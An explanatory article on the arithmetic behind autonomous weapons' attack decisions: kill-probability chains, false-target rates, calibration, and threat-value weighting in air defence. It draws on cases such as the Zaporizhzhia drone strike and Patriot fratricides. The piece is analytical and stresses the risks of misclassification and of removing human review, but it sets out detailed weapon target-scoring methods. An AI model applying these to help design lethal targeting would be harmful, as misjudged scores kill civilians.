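# How autonomous weapons weigh the chance of success against the importance of a target

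## What an attack rule is and where such rules are used

An attack rule is the procedure that turns a weapon system's estimates into a decision to attack or hold. Many of the rules engineers have published combine two estimates, the chance that an attack will succeed and the importance of the target, into one score.

The estimates of a target's importance and the chance of destroying it can favour different targets. Suppose an armed drone with a single warhead detects an air-defence radar and a supply truck nearby on its camera. In this invented example, the designers have given the radar an importance of 100 and the truck an importance of 10. The software estimates a one-in-five chance of destroying the radar and a nine-in-ten chance of destroying the truck. Should the drone attack the radar, which it will probably fail to destroy, attack the truck, or fly on?

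Given the same sensor data, the drone may attack the radar, the truck or neither, depending on a few lines of arithmetic written before the launch. If the software multiplies chance of success by importance, the radar scores 20 and the truck 9, so the drone attacks the radar. If the software first discards every target with a less than even chance of success, it discards the radar, and the drone attacks the truck. If the designers have also ruled out any attack that scores below 15, the software discards the truck too, and the drone attacks neither.

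### Weapons that select targets and software that advises

It matters whether a person reviews that score before an attack. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Outlook India (2026) attributes nearly the same wording to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* attributes it to Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the ICRC, the person who launches such a weapon does not choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

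A decision-support system, by contrast, is software that ranks targets or proposes attacks and leaves the decision to a person.

Many weapons come close to being autonomous under the definition above. With drones in Ukraine, an operator usually finds and marks a target, and software flies the last few seconds, holding its lock even if jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, according to the Hindustan Times. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones carry out much of the interception themselves, though Outlook India reports that the country's defence ministry maintains that an operator picks the target and gives the command. Neither kind of drone meets the definition, because a person has chosen what to hit. The definition is also less settled than the shared wording suggests. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*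 that no one can agree on what the term means. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the international talks in Geneva ended their November 2026 conference with two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

In a decision-support system, the radar's score of 20 puts it at the top of a list that an operator reviews. The operator may notice that the shot has only a one-in-five chance, that a block of flats stands behind the radar, or that the "radar" is a water tank on a trailer. The operator can act on any of these facts even if the formula leaves it out. With an autonomous weapon, no operator makes this check, so anything the designers left out of the score, or out of the conditions attached to it, plays no part in the decision.

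The contrast is less clear in practice. An operator who has four seconds to answer and approves every proposal contributes very little beyond the score. Similarly, Outlook India notes that whether a person is popularly described as "in the loop" or "on the loop", their actual control depends on how the system works, how a force deploys it, and whether anyone can step in before the attack.

### From detection to attack

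The score comes late in a chain of steps, and it inherits the errors of the earlier ones.

The first step is detection, in which a sensor registers something such as a radar echo or a warm patch in a thermal image. The next is classification, in which the software compares the object's heat, movement, shape or speed with a target profile that people defined in advance, and labels it, usually with a confidence score. For camera-guided drones, the profile comes from training. Developers show the software thousands of images until it can recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person", as Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul”* explains in its account of the Russian drones discussed below.

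Automatic target recognition still produced a significant number of errors in late 2026, according to Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, whom UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites by way of the BBC. If the software misclassifies a bus as a missile launcher, every later step may work as designed and still give the bus a launcher's importance. A false target is an object, such as this bus, that is not a lawful or intended target but that the software may mistake for one.

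Next, the software assigns a number to the threat or target. In air defence, this is a threat value, which measures how dangerous an approaching aircraft or missile is to whatever the battery is protecting. For a weapon that searches for targets, it is a target value, which measures how much destroying the target is worth to the attacker.

The next step is to match weapons to targets. Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, a thesis from Stellenbosch University, describes how air-defence software typically does this. The software weights each threat's chance of survival by its threat value, adds up the results, and looks for the allocation with the smallest total.

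Suppose a battery has one interceptor left and two aircraft are approaching. Aircraft A has a threat value of 10, and the interceptor has a 0.3 chance of destroying it. Aircraft B has a threat value of 3, and the interceptor has a 0.8 chance of destroying it. If the battery fires at A, the total threat expected to remain is 10 × 0.7 for A plus 3 for B, or 10. If it fires at B, the total is 10 for A plus 3 × 0.2 for B, or 10.6. The software chooses the lower total, so it proposes firing at A, even though that shot will probably miss. Stopping the more dangerous aircraft three times in ten may well be better than stopping the other eight times in ten. But the proposal depends on the threat values, which rate A as more than three times as dangerous as B. If the values had been 7 and 3, the software would have proposed firing at B.

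The last step is to decide whether to attack or hold. In the systems that Truter describes, the software displays its proposed allocation and a human operator decides. In an autonomous weapon, the software makes this decision too.

### Probability, expected value, weight and threshold

Four notions from everyday reasoning carry most of the argument about attack rules, and a trip to a shop is enough to introduce them.

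A shop across town has a bicycle at 200 euros off, but it has probably been sold already. A buyer puts the probability that it is still there at 0.2, so she would expect to find it on about two of ten such trips. The expected value of the trip is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.2 × 200 euros for finding the bicycle plus 0.8 × 0 for not finding it, or 40 euros. If the journey costs her 20 euros in fares and time, by this measure she should go, even though she will most likely come home with nothing. The 40 euros is an average over many such trips, since on any one trip she gets either the full 200 euro discount or none.

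The 20 euros is a threshold, the level a score must reach before she acts. She could instead set a threshold on the probability alone, such as not crossing town for less than an even chance, and then she would stay at home.

Instead of using euros, she could give each consideration a mark out of ten, with 2 for the chance of finding the bicycle and 9 for the size of the bargain. She then gives each mark a weight, which is a number that sets how much the mark counts. With a weight of 0.3 on the chance and 0.7 on the bargain, the total is 0.6 + 6.3 = 6.9. With equal weights it is 5.5. If she goes only for a total of 6 or more, she would go with the first set of weights but not with equal ones.

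Only one of these numbers, the 0.2, is an estimate of a fact and could be wrong. She chose the weights and the thresholds herself. Likewise, a weapon's sensors can inform the estimate of success, but people set the importance of a radar, the weights and the thresholds, usually long before anyone knows where the weapon will be.

Her calculation also gives failure a value of zero, which is about right for a wasted bus ride. An attack rule that only multiplies the chance of success by the target's importance makes the same assumption. It is a much odder assumption for a warhead, because one that misses the target the software selected still comes down somewhere.

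### What is publicly known about use

Such scoring is best established in air defence. Truter writes that many systems in service around the world compute threat values and suggest weapon allocations, but that the field is confidential and the open literature seldom describes how they work. This confidentiality affected his own research. Although he had a bursary from the Armaments Corporation of South Africa and a supervisor who knew the subject well, he demonstrated his evaluation method on a scenario that he calls near-realistic but hypothetical, using algorithms developed in South Africa.

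More detailed rules are available for experimental search munitions because researchers published them along with the simulations. These munitions were small flying weapons of the early 2000s, meant to search an area and attack the targets they recognised.

The public record on the drones now flying in Ukraine is mostly about whether they select targets at all. An earlier assessment, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, held that drones with machine learning on board still needed an operator for jobs such as identifying a target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reached a different conclusion about one Russian model, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but none of the parts an operator would need to control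 them. Observers had also seen the drones pick targets independently. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a Ukrainian drone developer, who has an interest in the product, claimed in June 2026 that ten drones had lost their link and gone on to find and attack Russian soldiers by themselves.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

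The most closely documented case so far is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Operators sent about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence.

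The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Inside drones of this type, called Molniya, investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted, so specialists could examine its code and the terrain images it stored for navigation. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack. They believe operators programmed the flight to the petrol station, where the software picked out a target, most likely the propane tanks.

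Some parts of that reconstruction are better supported than others. The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but they do not show that it selected its own target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. The case for target selection therefore depends mainly on the code, and the public has only the statements of Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the pictures was its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Russia has not publicly confirmed that its drones select targets autonomously.

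Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of targeting, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings holding up. They probably do. The lack of radio traffic, the onboard computer and the reported contents of the code all fit together, and a drone following a programmed route would hardly need software that recognises propane tanks.

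The available evidence does not show how the drone scored its target. Digi24 reports that Ukrainian officials said Russia had aimed these drones at petrol pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment centres. If one drone's software can recognise several such things and two of them come into view together, it needs a way to choose between them. It might use a table of target values, its confidence in each label, or the order in which the objects appeared. The last two would not take importance into account. The recovered hardware is compatible with all three methods, and the published findings do not include the confidence level at which the drone would attack or show whether its software estimated a chance of success. The drone failed to hit the tanks, but that does not show whether its software had rated a miss as likely.

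Officials sometimes talk as if they knew the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone* quotes the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov as saying that another Russian drone, the MS001, identifies targets and "selects the highest-value one". Taken literally, this describes a weapon that ranks targets by importance and ignores the odds of success. He may equally have meant, loosely, that the drone selects a tank over a truck. Neither Klochkov nor anyone in Russia gave a formula.

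So the arithmetic that outsiders can check comes mostly from engineering papers, where it was tested on simulated targets with made-up values. Armies and manufacturers have seldom disclosed how closely their weapons in service follow it.

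## What the probability of success measures

The probability of success is the estimated chance that an attack achieves its intended effect on a real target. No sensor measures it directly. In the published work on search munitions, engineers calculate it by multiplying smaller probabilities, one for each thing that has to go right.

### Four things that have to go right

For one munition that comes across one real target, Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, a master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives this product:

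P(kill | encounter) = P(line of sight) × P(recognition) × P(hit | recognition) × P(kill | hit)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(kill | hit) is the chance that the weapon destroys the target once it has hit it.

The probability of line of sight is the chance that nothing blocks the munition's view of the target. It depends on terrain, trees and buildings, and on the munition's height and viewing angle. Recognition depends on the sensor and the software, and Gillen splits it into the chance that the software detects an object and the chance that it then labels it correctly. The chance of a hit depends mostly on guidance. The chance that a hit destroys the target depends on the warhead and on how well protected the target is.

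If the view is clear and the other three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. If something blocks the view one time in five, the product drops to 0.29.

A quoted "probability of kill" can cover different parts of this chain, so it means little unless its condition is stated. In the example it is 0.5 given a hit, but 0.36 given an encounter. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses the term for guidance, hit and kill together, which would make it 0.4.

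Another approach merges the last two links. Washburn (2000), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, starts from a damage function, which gives the chance that a weapon kills the target when it lands a given distance away. He then averages this over all the distances by which the weapon might miss. The simplest case is a warhead that destroys everything within a radius R and nothing beyond it, with shots scattered evenly around the target. If half the shots land within a distance C of the target, then

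P(kill) = 1 − 0.5^(R²/C²)

The estimated chance of a kill depends heavily on accuracy. It is 50% when C equals R, but falls to 16% if C doubles, for instance because of jamming.

Washburn also assumes that each shot either kills the target or leaves it unscathed. He concedes that this is often unrealistic, but says that practically all analysis relies on it. A radar disabled for a day is neither killed nor unscathed, though some attackers would count that as success.

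### Real targets, false targets and the confusion matrix

Gillen's product assumes that the weapon has encountered a real target. In flight, the weapon has only a report from its recognition software, which may be wrong. An attack rule therefore needs the probability that a reported target is real, which can be very different from the probability that the software reports a real target.

Engineers describe the software's errors with a confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of object. Here is a simple one with invented numbers:

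| | Real target | False target |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as a target | 90% | 5% |
| Not reported as a target | 10% | 95% |

When false targets far outnumber real ones, many of the software's reports can be wrong even if it rarely mistakes a false target for a real one. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) assumes ten false targets for every real one in one of its examples. Suppose that, at this ratio, the software reports 9 of 10 real targets and 5 of 100 false ones. Then 9 of its 14 reports, or about 64%, are right.

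The same sensor's target reports would be correct about 95% of the time if real and false targets were equally common, and only about 15% of the time if there were a hundred false targets for every real one. Designers can reduce the false reports by raising the sensor's threshold, but the software then misses more real targets.

The ratio is hard to know in advance. According to Jacques, it depends on the target and the place. He expects far fewer false attacks in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van around a highway intersection. Sensor tests can measure the 5% but not the number of vans.

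More detailed matrices distinguish several kinds of object. Gillen's simulation includes high-priority targets, low-priority targets, non-targets and clutter. He makes the software twice as likely to mistake a non-target for a low-priority target as for a high-priority one, reasoning that a non-target looks more like a cargo truck than like a tank or a missile launcher. Jacques does not count mistaking one kind of real target for another as a false attack. That is reasonable for counting attacks on the wrong objects, but the software would still give the target the wrong importance.

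The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a real case in which friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot air-defence missile system's performance there. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. In two incidents, batteries fired at friendly aircraft that the system had classified as attacking missiles, killing three aircrew.

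Two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but on these counts, two of the eleven objects the batteries fired at were friendly. The comparison is rough, since some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. But it shows that the error rate per aircraft can be very low even when a high share of attacks are mistaken. The board said that with some 60 fire units deployed, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone.

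Patriot had operators, but its operating protocol was largely automatic, and the operators were trained to trust the software. The board concluded that this approach was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

### A likely miss and a likely mistake

In the worked example, a reported target is real 64% of the time. If the chance of a hit is 0.8 and the chance of a kill given a hit is 0.5, the probability of success is 0.64 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 26%.

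An observer may instead have identified the target for certain, but the target is so well protected that the attack has only a 26% chance of destroying it. The probability of success is the same, so a rule that multiplies it by the target's importance would give both attacks the same score.

Out of fourteen attacks, between three and four would succeed in either case. If the targets are identified with certainty, the failed attacks are all aimed at the right object. With the uncertain reports, five of the fourteen attacks would be aimed at the wrong object. If those objects are as easy to hit and destroy as the real targets, the weapons would destroy two of them.

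A single number for success therefore doesn't distinguish a likely miss from a likely mistake, in which an accurate weapon goes to an object that nobody meant to attack. A miss can also kill people, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone hit an apartment building. But the danger from a miss depends on what is near the target, and a planner who knows the target's location can at least examine that.

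Firing additional weapons helps much more against a target that is certainly real than against one that may not be. Suppose the attacker fires twice at the same object, and the second shot's chances do not depend on the first. The chance of success rises from 26% to 45% against the certain target, but only to 41% against the uncertain one. Further shots at the uncertain target can never raise the chance above 64%, because over a third of the time there is no real target.

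Gillen found something similar when he simulated munitions that could call others to a target they had found. Cooperation helped most when warheads were weak. It helped less when munitions failed to recognize targets, and it could not make up for a high rate of attacks on false targets.

Mistakes also defeat the attacker's own purpose, since a munition that attacks a false target can no longer find the real one. Jacques works this out for a single munition that searches an area A for a single target and would attack false targets at an average rate of α per square kilometre. The chance that it reaches the real target before wasting itself is

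P(encounter) = (1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

For an area of 50 square kilometres, a recognition chance of 0.8 and a kill chance of 0.8, the formula gives the mission about a 50% chance of success with one false attack per 100 square kilometres, and about 13% with one per 10 square kilometres. Jacques, who had managed a programme to demonstrate such a munition, reports that earlier analyses found the false attack rate to be the most critical factor in how well search munitions perform.

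So even an attacker who does not care about the people in the wrong vehicle has a reason to estimate the two kinds of failure separately. That reason disappears once weapons are cheap enough to waste, but the harm to those people stays the same.

### From the test range to combat

The inputs to the chain come from different tests. Jacques lists flight tests and simulations for guidance, warhead tests for the chance of a kill, and, for the confusion matrix, "captive" flights in which an aircraft carries the sensor over objects without releasing a weapon. Washburn assumes the damage function is known, to avoid the statistical problem of estimating it.

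Combat should provide a better check, but even there people disagree about what counts as success. The U.S. Army (2004) stated that Patriot had destroyed all nine of the missiles it engaged in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, because only eight engagements had enough observations from other sensors. The disagreement over Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War was much larger. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues were still reviewing it eight years later in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999), which considered two official Army studies and a separate analysis by two MIT scientists. If experts can dispute the outcomes of attacks for that long, a probability derived from those outcomes deserves some suspicion.

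Tests sometimes reveal the problem in advance. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board said it remained puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the system.

An opponent also has good reason to make the test results obsolete. Smoke can block the view, camouflage can prevent recognition, jamming can disrupt the guidance and extra armour can protect against the warhead. Decoys add false targets designed to fool the sensor. Suppose the opponent adds 10 decoys to the area with the 10 real targets and 100 ordinary false ones, and the software reports 6 of the decoys as targets. It now makes 20 reports, of which 9 are right. The chance of success has fallen from 26% to 18%, but software that uses the old figures will still calculate 26%.

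### When the links are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the exact probability of success if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. The result can be wrong if engineers instead multiply averages from separate tests of each step.

Suppose the air is clear half the time and hazy the other half. In clear air, recognition and a hit each have a chance of 0.9, and in haze each has a chance of 0.5. Each averages 0.7, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.49. The true chance of both is 0.53, because most recognitions happen in clear air, where a hit is also more likely. Multiplying the averages therefore slightly underestimates the chance of success here. It would overestimate it if whatever made recognition easier made a hit harder.

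Errors that several weapons share are more serious. If two independent shots each have a 50% chance of killing a target, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. But if both weapons use the same wrong position, they may land close together in the wrong place. Washburn calls this a bias error. In the extreme case, the chance stays at 50% despite the second shot. He suggests aiming the shots in a pattern around the estimated position. This is a sensible way to handle a position error, but it doesn't help if the object was never a target.

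A second look has the same weakness. Jacques gives an example with three types of non-target, which make up 60%, 10% and 30% of all non-targets. The software mistakes them for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, or 10% on average. An object that one munition has mistaken for a target is more likely to be of the third type, so the chance that a second munition makes the same error rises to 14.5%.

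Some rules require two munitions to classify an object as a target before either attacks it. Jacques calculates that such a rule has large benefits where false attacks are common, in one case raising the chance of mission success from 14% to 38%. But that calculation assumes the two classifications are independent. If one munition misclassifies a water tank on a trailer as a radar, the next one running the same software and flying the same path will probably do so too.

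### Calibration

Estimates are calibrated if things rated at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Confidence scores from recognition software are not necessarily calibrated. A score of 0.9 may mean only that the image fits one label much better than the others the software was trained to recognize.

Even a score that is calibrated on the test range can be wrong elsewhere. Suppose the developers tested the sensor from the worked example on equal numbers of real and false targets. Its reports would be right 95% of the time, and the developers might reasonably program the weapon to assign them 95% confidence. In an area with ten false targets for every real one, the reports would be right only 64% of the time. The weapon might show no sign of the error, because its sensor and software would not have changed.

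Calibrating the probability of success is not enough to show how often a weapon attacks real targets. A 26% estimate can be perfectly calibrated both for a target that is certainly real but has a 26% chance of being destroyed and for one that may not be real. Telling these cases apart requires a separate check of how often the attacked object was real, which takes many attacks and a reliable record of what each one hit.

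### A known 10% and an unknown probability

An engineer may set the probability of success in the software to 0.1 because the weapon succeeded in 100 of 1,000 realistic trials, or because nobody has tried it against this kind of target and 0.1 seemed a cautious guess.

The difference matters when many weapons use the same number, because they all share the error in the guess. It arguably doesn't matter for a single attack that has to happen now or never. If 10% is the best estimate, it is the right number to use for that attack, whatever it is based on.

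Suppose twenty drones attack, each with a known and independent 10% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is about 12%. Now suppose the true chance is either zero or 20% for all of them, with both equally likely. Any one drone still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that all twenty fail is about 51%. Waiting is also more useful in the second case, because another look or a further trial could settle which chance is the true one, while it would do little to improve on a well-measured 10%.

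Belief functions are one way to represent this ignorance explicitly. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare* (Hammond, 2017), a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, uses them to rank threats to a warship. Ordinary probabilities for and against a claim must add up to one, but a belief function can leave part of the total unassigned to represent what is unknown. With no evidence, the belief for and the belief against can both be zero. A conventional Bayesian network, which works with ordinary probabilities, cannot distinguish having no evidence from having good evidence that the chances are equal.

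In one of Hammond's examples, an officer is 70% to 90% confident that a target will launch a weapon if its fire-control radar is on. The method assigns 0.7 to a launch and 0.1 to no launch, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. It could do the same for the chance that a reported truck is real or that a warhead will destroy it.

Hammond thinks the approach is more likely to give realistic rankings but is significantly more complex mathematically. It is more complex because belief can be assigned to any combination of possibilities, such as "tank or truck, but not bus", as well as to each one alone. Three possible labels allow seven such combinations, and ten allow 1,023. His own model for ships combines eighteen assignments of belief, nine for general knowledge and nine for the evidence at hand, and he cautions that its rules are not necessarily the most accurate. People still have to supply figures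 such as the 70% and the 90%, and those can be guesses too.

Hammond's method ends by turning the beliefs back into ordinary probabilities to produce a ranking. The standard conversion divides the unassigned part equally between the possibilities, so the officer's 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 become an 80% chance of a launch. An attack rule that receives only this 80% treats it the same as an 80% based on a thousand trials. The extra mathematics is much more useful if the rule also receives the unassigned part, and the weapon holds fire or looks again when that part is large.

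## What the importance of a target measures

Many attack rules also use a number for the target's importance. Engineers can estimate the chance of success by firing warheads at a hundred trucks and counting how many they destroy, but no trial will show that a radar is worth 100 and a truck 10. Importance also means different things in different systems, so the same object can score high in one and close to zero in another.

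### Worth to the enemy, worth to the attacker, and danger

The US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), a manual for the staffs who choose and rank targets, separates two of these meanings. A high-value target is one the enemy commander needs to complete his mission. A high-payoff target is one whose loss to the enemy would contribute significantly to the success of the attacker's plan.

If the enemy supplies its front line over a single bridge, that bridge is a high-value target. But if the attacker's own tanks have to cross it two days later, destroying it would hurt the attacker's plan, so it is not a high-payoff target. Similarly, according to the manual, leading an insurgent cell may not be reason enough to target someone, because the cell may find a replacement quickly or carry on without one.

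Air defence mostly uses threat value, which measures the danger a target poses. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) leaves tanker aircraft out of its model because they pose no direct threat to the defended sites. Yet enemy fighters may be unable to reach those sites without refuelling, so a tanker can be a high-value target and a high-payoff target with a threat value of zero. A cheap attack drone heading for a command post has a high threat value and the battery has to stop it, even though the enemy may have thousands more and losing it would hardly affect them.

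None of the three is the same as military advantage, the concept that the laws of war use.

Even within air defence, importance can mean the danger an attacker poses or the value of what it is attacking. Önel and Bozkaya (2022), in *An Evaluation on Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, describe one approach that tries to destroy the most dangerous targets and another that tries to save the most valuable assets. Success in the first is the total importance of the destroyed threats divided by that of all the threats. In the second, it is the total importance of the surviving assets divided by that of all the assets.

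The two measures can give very different results. Suppose three aircraft have threat values of 5, 3 and 2, and the battery shoots down the first two, removing 80% of the threat. If the third aircraft then destroys a command post that accounts for 8 of the 10 points given to the defended assets, only 20% of the value on the ground survives. To avoid this, the software needs data on which asset each aircraft is heading for, which the first approach does not require.

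Sometimes a single number has to stand for more than one of these things. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, give each type of threat a coefficient between 0 and 1, such as 0.2 for a small drone and 0.75 for a cruise missile. They describe it in one place as the threat's relative operational importance and in another as its difficulty or danger. In their equations it has only one effect, which is to lower the chance of interception:

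P(interception) = P(base) × M × (1 − αK)

K is the coefficient, M is how well the interceptor suits the threat, and α sets how much K counts. With invented values of 0.8 for the base chance, 1 for M and 0.4 for α, the same interceptor has a 74% chance of intercepting the drone and a 56% chance of intercepting the cruise missile. A higher chance of interception raises the score of a proposed shot, so the software ranks the shot at the drone higher unless the terms for time and cost make up the difference.

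That makes sense if K measures difficulty, but it is backwards if K measures importance. In the paper's simulations, the method achieved 10.7% more expected kills than a rule that always engages the closest threat. But this count weights all twenty threats equally, so it does not show whether the method was better at stopping the missiles or only the drones. The paper leaves the value of the defended assets to future work.

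### How air-defence software computes a threat value

Önel and Bozkaya sort the inputs to a threat value into three groups. Proximity covers how close the aircraft is, or how soon it could arrive. Capability covers the damage it could do, and intent covers whether it behaves like an attacker. Radar can measure speed, height and course, but the software has to infer intent from signs such as the aircraft turning towards the asset or switching on its fire-control radar.

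Roux and van Vuuren propose several simple measures, each scaled between 0 and 1. One uses the time the aircraft would need to reach the asset, with less time giving a higher value. Another uses the distance at which the aircraft would pass the asset if it kept to its course. A third uses the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the asset. On this measure, an aircraft flying straight at the asset gets 1, one flying 60 degrees off gets 0.5, and one flying away gets 0.

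The software then combines the values for the different assets:

T = V₁T₁ + V₂T₂ + … + VₙTₙ

T₁ is the aircraft's threat value for the first asset and V₁ is that asset's priority. The priorities add up to 1, and people set them before the battery deploys. For each asset, they consider how much it matters to the mission, how easy it is to repair and how vulnerable it is.

Suppose a battery defends a command post with a priority of 0.7 and a depot with a priority of 0.3. One aircraft has a threat value of 0.2 for the post and 0.9 for the depot. Multiplying each threat value by the asset's priority and adding the results gives a total of 0.41. A second aircraft has threat values of 0.6 for the post and 0.1 for the depot, which give 0.45, so it ranks first. If the two assets had equal priority, the totals would be 0.55 and 0.35, and the first aircraft would rank first even though both aircraft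 were flying exactly as before.

Roux and van Vuuren also propose a more ambitious version, in which the threat value is the probability that the aircraft will destroy the asset. It combines the chance that the aircraft attacks, the chance that it hits and the chance that a hit destroys the asset. Because the threat value is a probability, multiplying it by the asset's worth gives an expected loss. This approach also discourages adding quantities measured in different units, a mistake they consider common in military work. But it requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics, which is hard to get.

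### Asking experts for the weights

When a threat value combines speed, height, weapons and other factors, either people set the weight of each factor or the software learns the weights from data. Experts usually find it hard to state a full set of weights directly. In the analytic hierarchy process, devised by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, they instead compare two factors at a time.

Suppose an expert judges speed to be twice as important as altitude, altitude three times as important as weapon range, and speed six times as important as weapon range. The answers go into a table:

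| | Speed | Altitude | Weapon range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Altitude | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weapon range | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

One way to get the weights is to divide each entry by its column total and then average each row. This gives 0.6 for speed, 0.3 for altitude and 0.1 for weapon range.

These answers fit together perfectly, since two times three is six. Real answers seldom do, so the method includes a consistency check:

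consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / R

Here n is the number of factors and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers fit perfectly and grows as they conflict. R is the average result for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three factors. The usual limit for the ratio is 0.1. If the expert had called speed four times as important as weapon range instead of six, the ratio would be about 0.02, which is acceptable. If the expert had called speed and weapon range equally important, it would be about 0.32, and the analyst should ask again.

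But the check doesn't show whether the weights are right. An expert who reversed every answer would give weapon range a weight of about 0.67 and speed about 0.11, and would pass with the same perfect score. The check also doesn't show whether a second expert disagrees or whether everyone left out a factor.

The analytic network process extends the method to factors that affect one another. A heavier weapon load, for instance, shortens an aircraft's range. The software puts all the comparisons into one large table and multiplies it by itself until the numbers stop changing, to include indirect effects. *Threat Evaluation In Air Defense Systems Using Analytic Network Process* (Ünver and Gürbüz, 2019) uses this process to rank eight aircraft in an invented scenario. Speed received the largest weight, about 0.19, followed by weapon load at 0.14, altitude at 0.13 and country of origin at 0.12.

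Two of the eight were commercial aircraft. They carried no weapons, but an earlier step had classed them as hostile because they were heading towards the defended asset without a known flight plan. They had the lowest threat values, 0.078 and 0.069, while a bomber had the highest, 0.185. According to Ünver and Gürbüz, the two airliners' values differed because of their countries of origin, which represented how friendly each country was to the defender. The scenario assumed that an airliner without a known flight plan belonged to the country where radar had detected it.

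The ranking looks sensible, but the eight values are scaled to add up to 1, so each is a share of the total threat. If the two airliners had been the only aircraft classed as hostile, each would have looked far more dangerous than the bomber does now. Adding aircraft lowers the existing values, and in some scoring methods it can reverse their order. Ünver and Gürbüz intend the values for setting priorities among targets, which is a reasonable use. A fixed value cannot serve as the threshold for attack, because each target's value depends on which other aircraft are scored with it.

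### A ranking does not say how much more

Many statements about importance are only rankings. A commander may rank a radar above a truck without saying whether it matters slightly more or fifty times more. A ranking is enough to choose between two targets only if the more important one is at least as easy to destroy.

Suppose target A ranks first and has a 0.2 chance of success, while target B ranks second and has a 0.5 chance. A programmer who codes the ranks as 3 and 2 gets these scores:

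A: 0.2 × 3 = 0.6
B: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0

The weapon attacks B. Another programmer codes the same ranks as 9 and 3:

A: 0.2 × 9 = 1.8
B: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

Now the weapon attacks A. Both programmers have followed the commander's ranking. The rule selects A whenever A is worth more than 2.5 times as much as B, because the chance of success against B is 2.5 times as high. Whether A is worth that much can't be determined from the ranking, which only orders the targets.

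Scaling a measured quantity can cause the same trouble. Suppose one aircraft is 60 seconds from the asset and the battery has a 0.5 chance of stopping it, while a second is 120 seconds away and the chance is 0.6. Software that starts at 1 and subtracts 0.1 for every minute gives the aircraft threat values of 0.9 and 0.8. Multiplying these by the chances of success gives 0.45 and 0.48, which favours firing at the second. Software that divides 60 by the number of seconds gives threat values of 1 and 0.5, and the products, 0.5 and 0.3, favour firing at the first. Roux and van Vuuren say only that the values should be "scaled appropriately". Either scale would do for a list that an operator reads from the top, because both give the first aircraft the higher threat value.

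If a rule multiplies importance by the chance of success, an importance of zero must also mean that destroying the target is worth nothing. The US Army manual includes a scoring tool called CARVER, which rates a target from 1 to 5 on criticality, its term for target value, and on five other factors. A 5 means that losing the target would stop the mission. Since the scale starts at 1, multiplying the scores by probabilities would count even the least critical target as a fifth as important as one rated 5. The manual's table also describes criticality scores of 4, 3 and 1 in the same words, "Loss Would Reduce Mission Performance". This is presumably an editing mistake, but two officers using the table could easily give the same target different scores.

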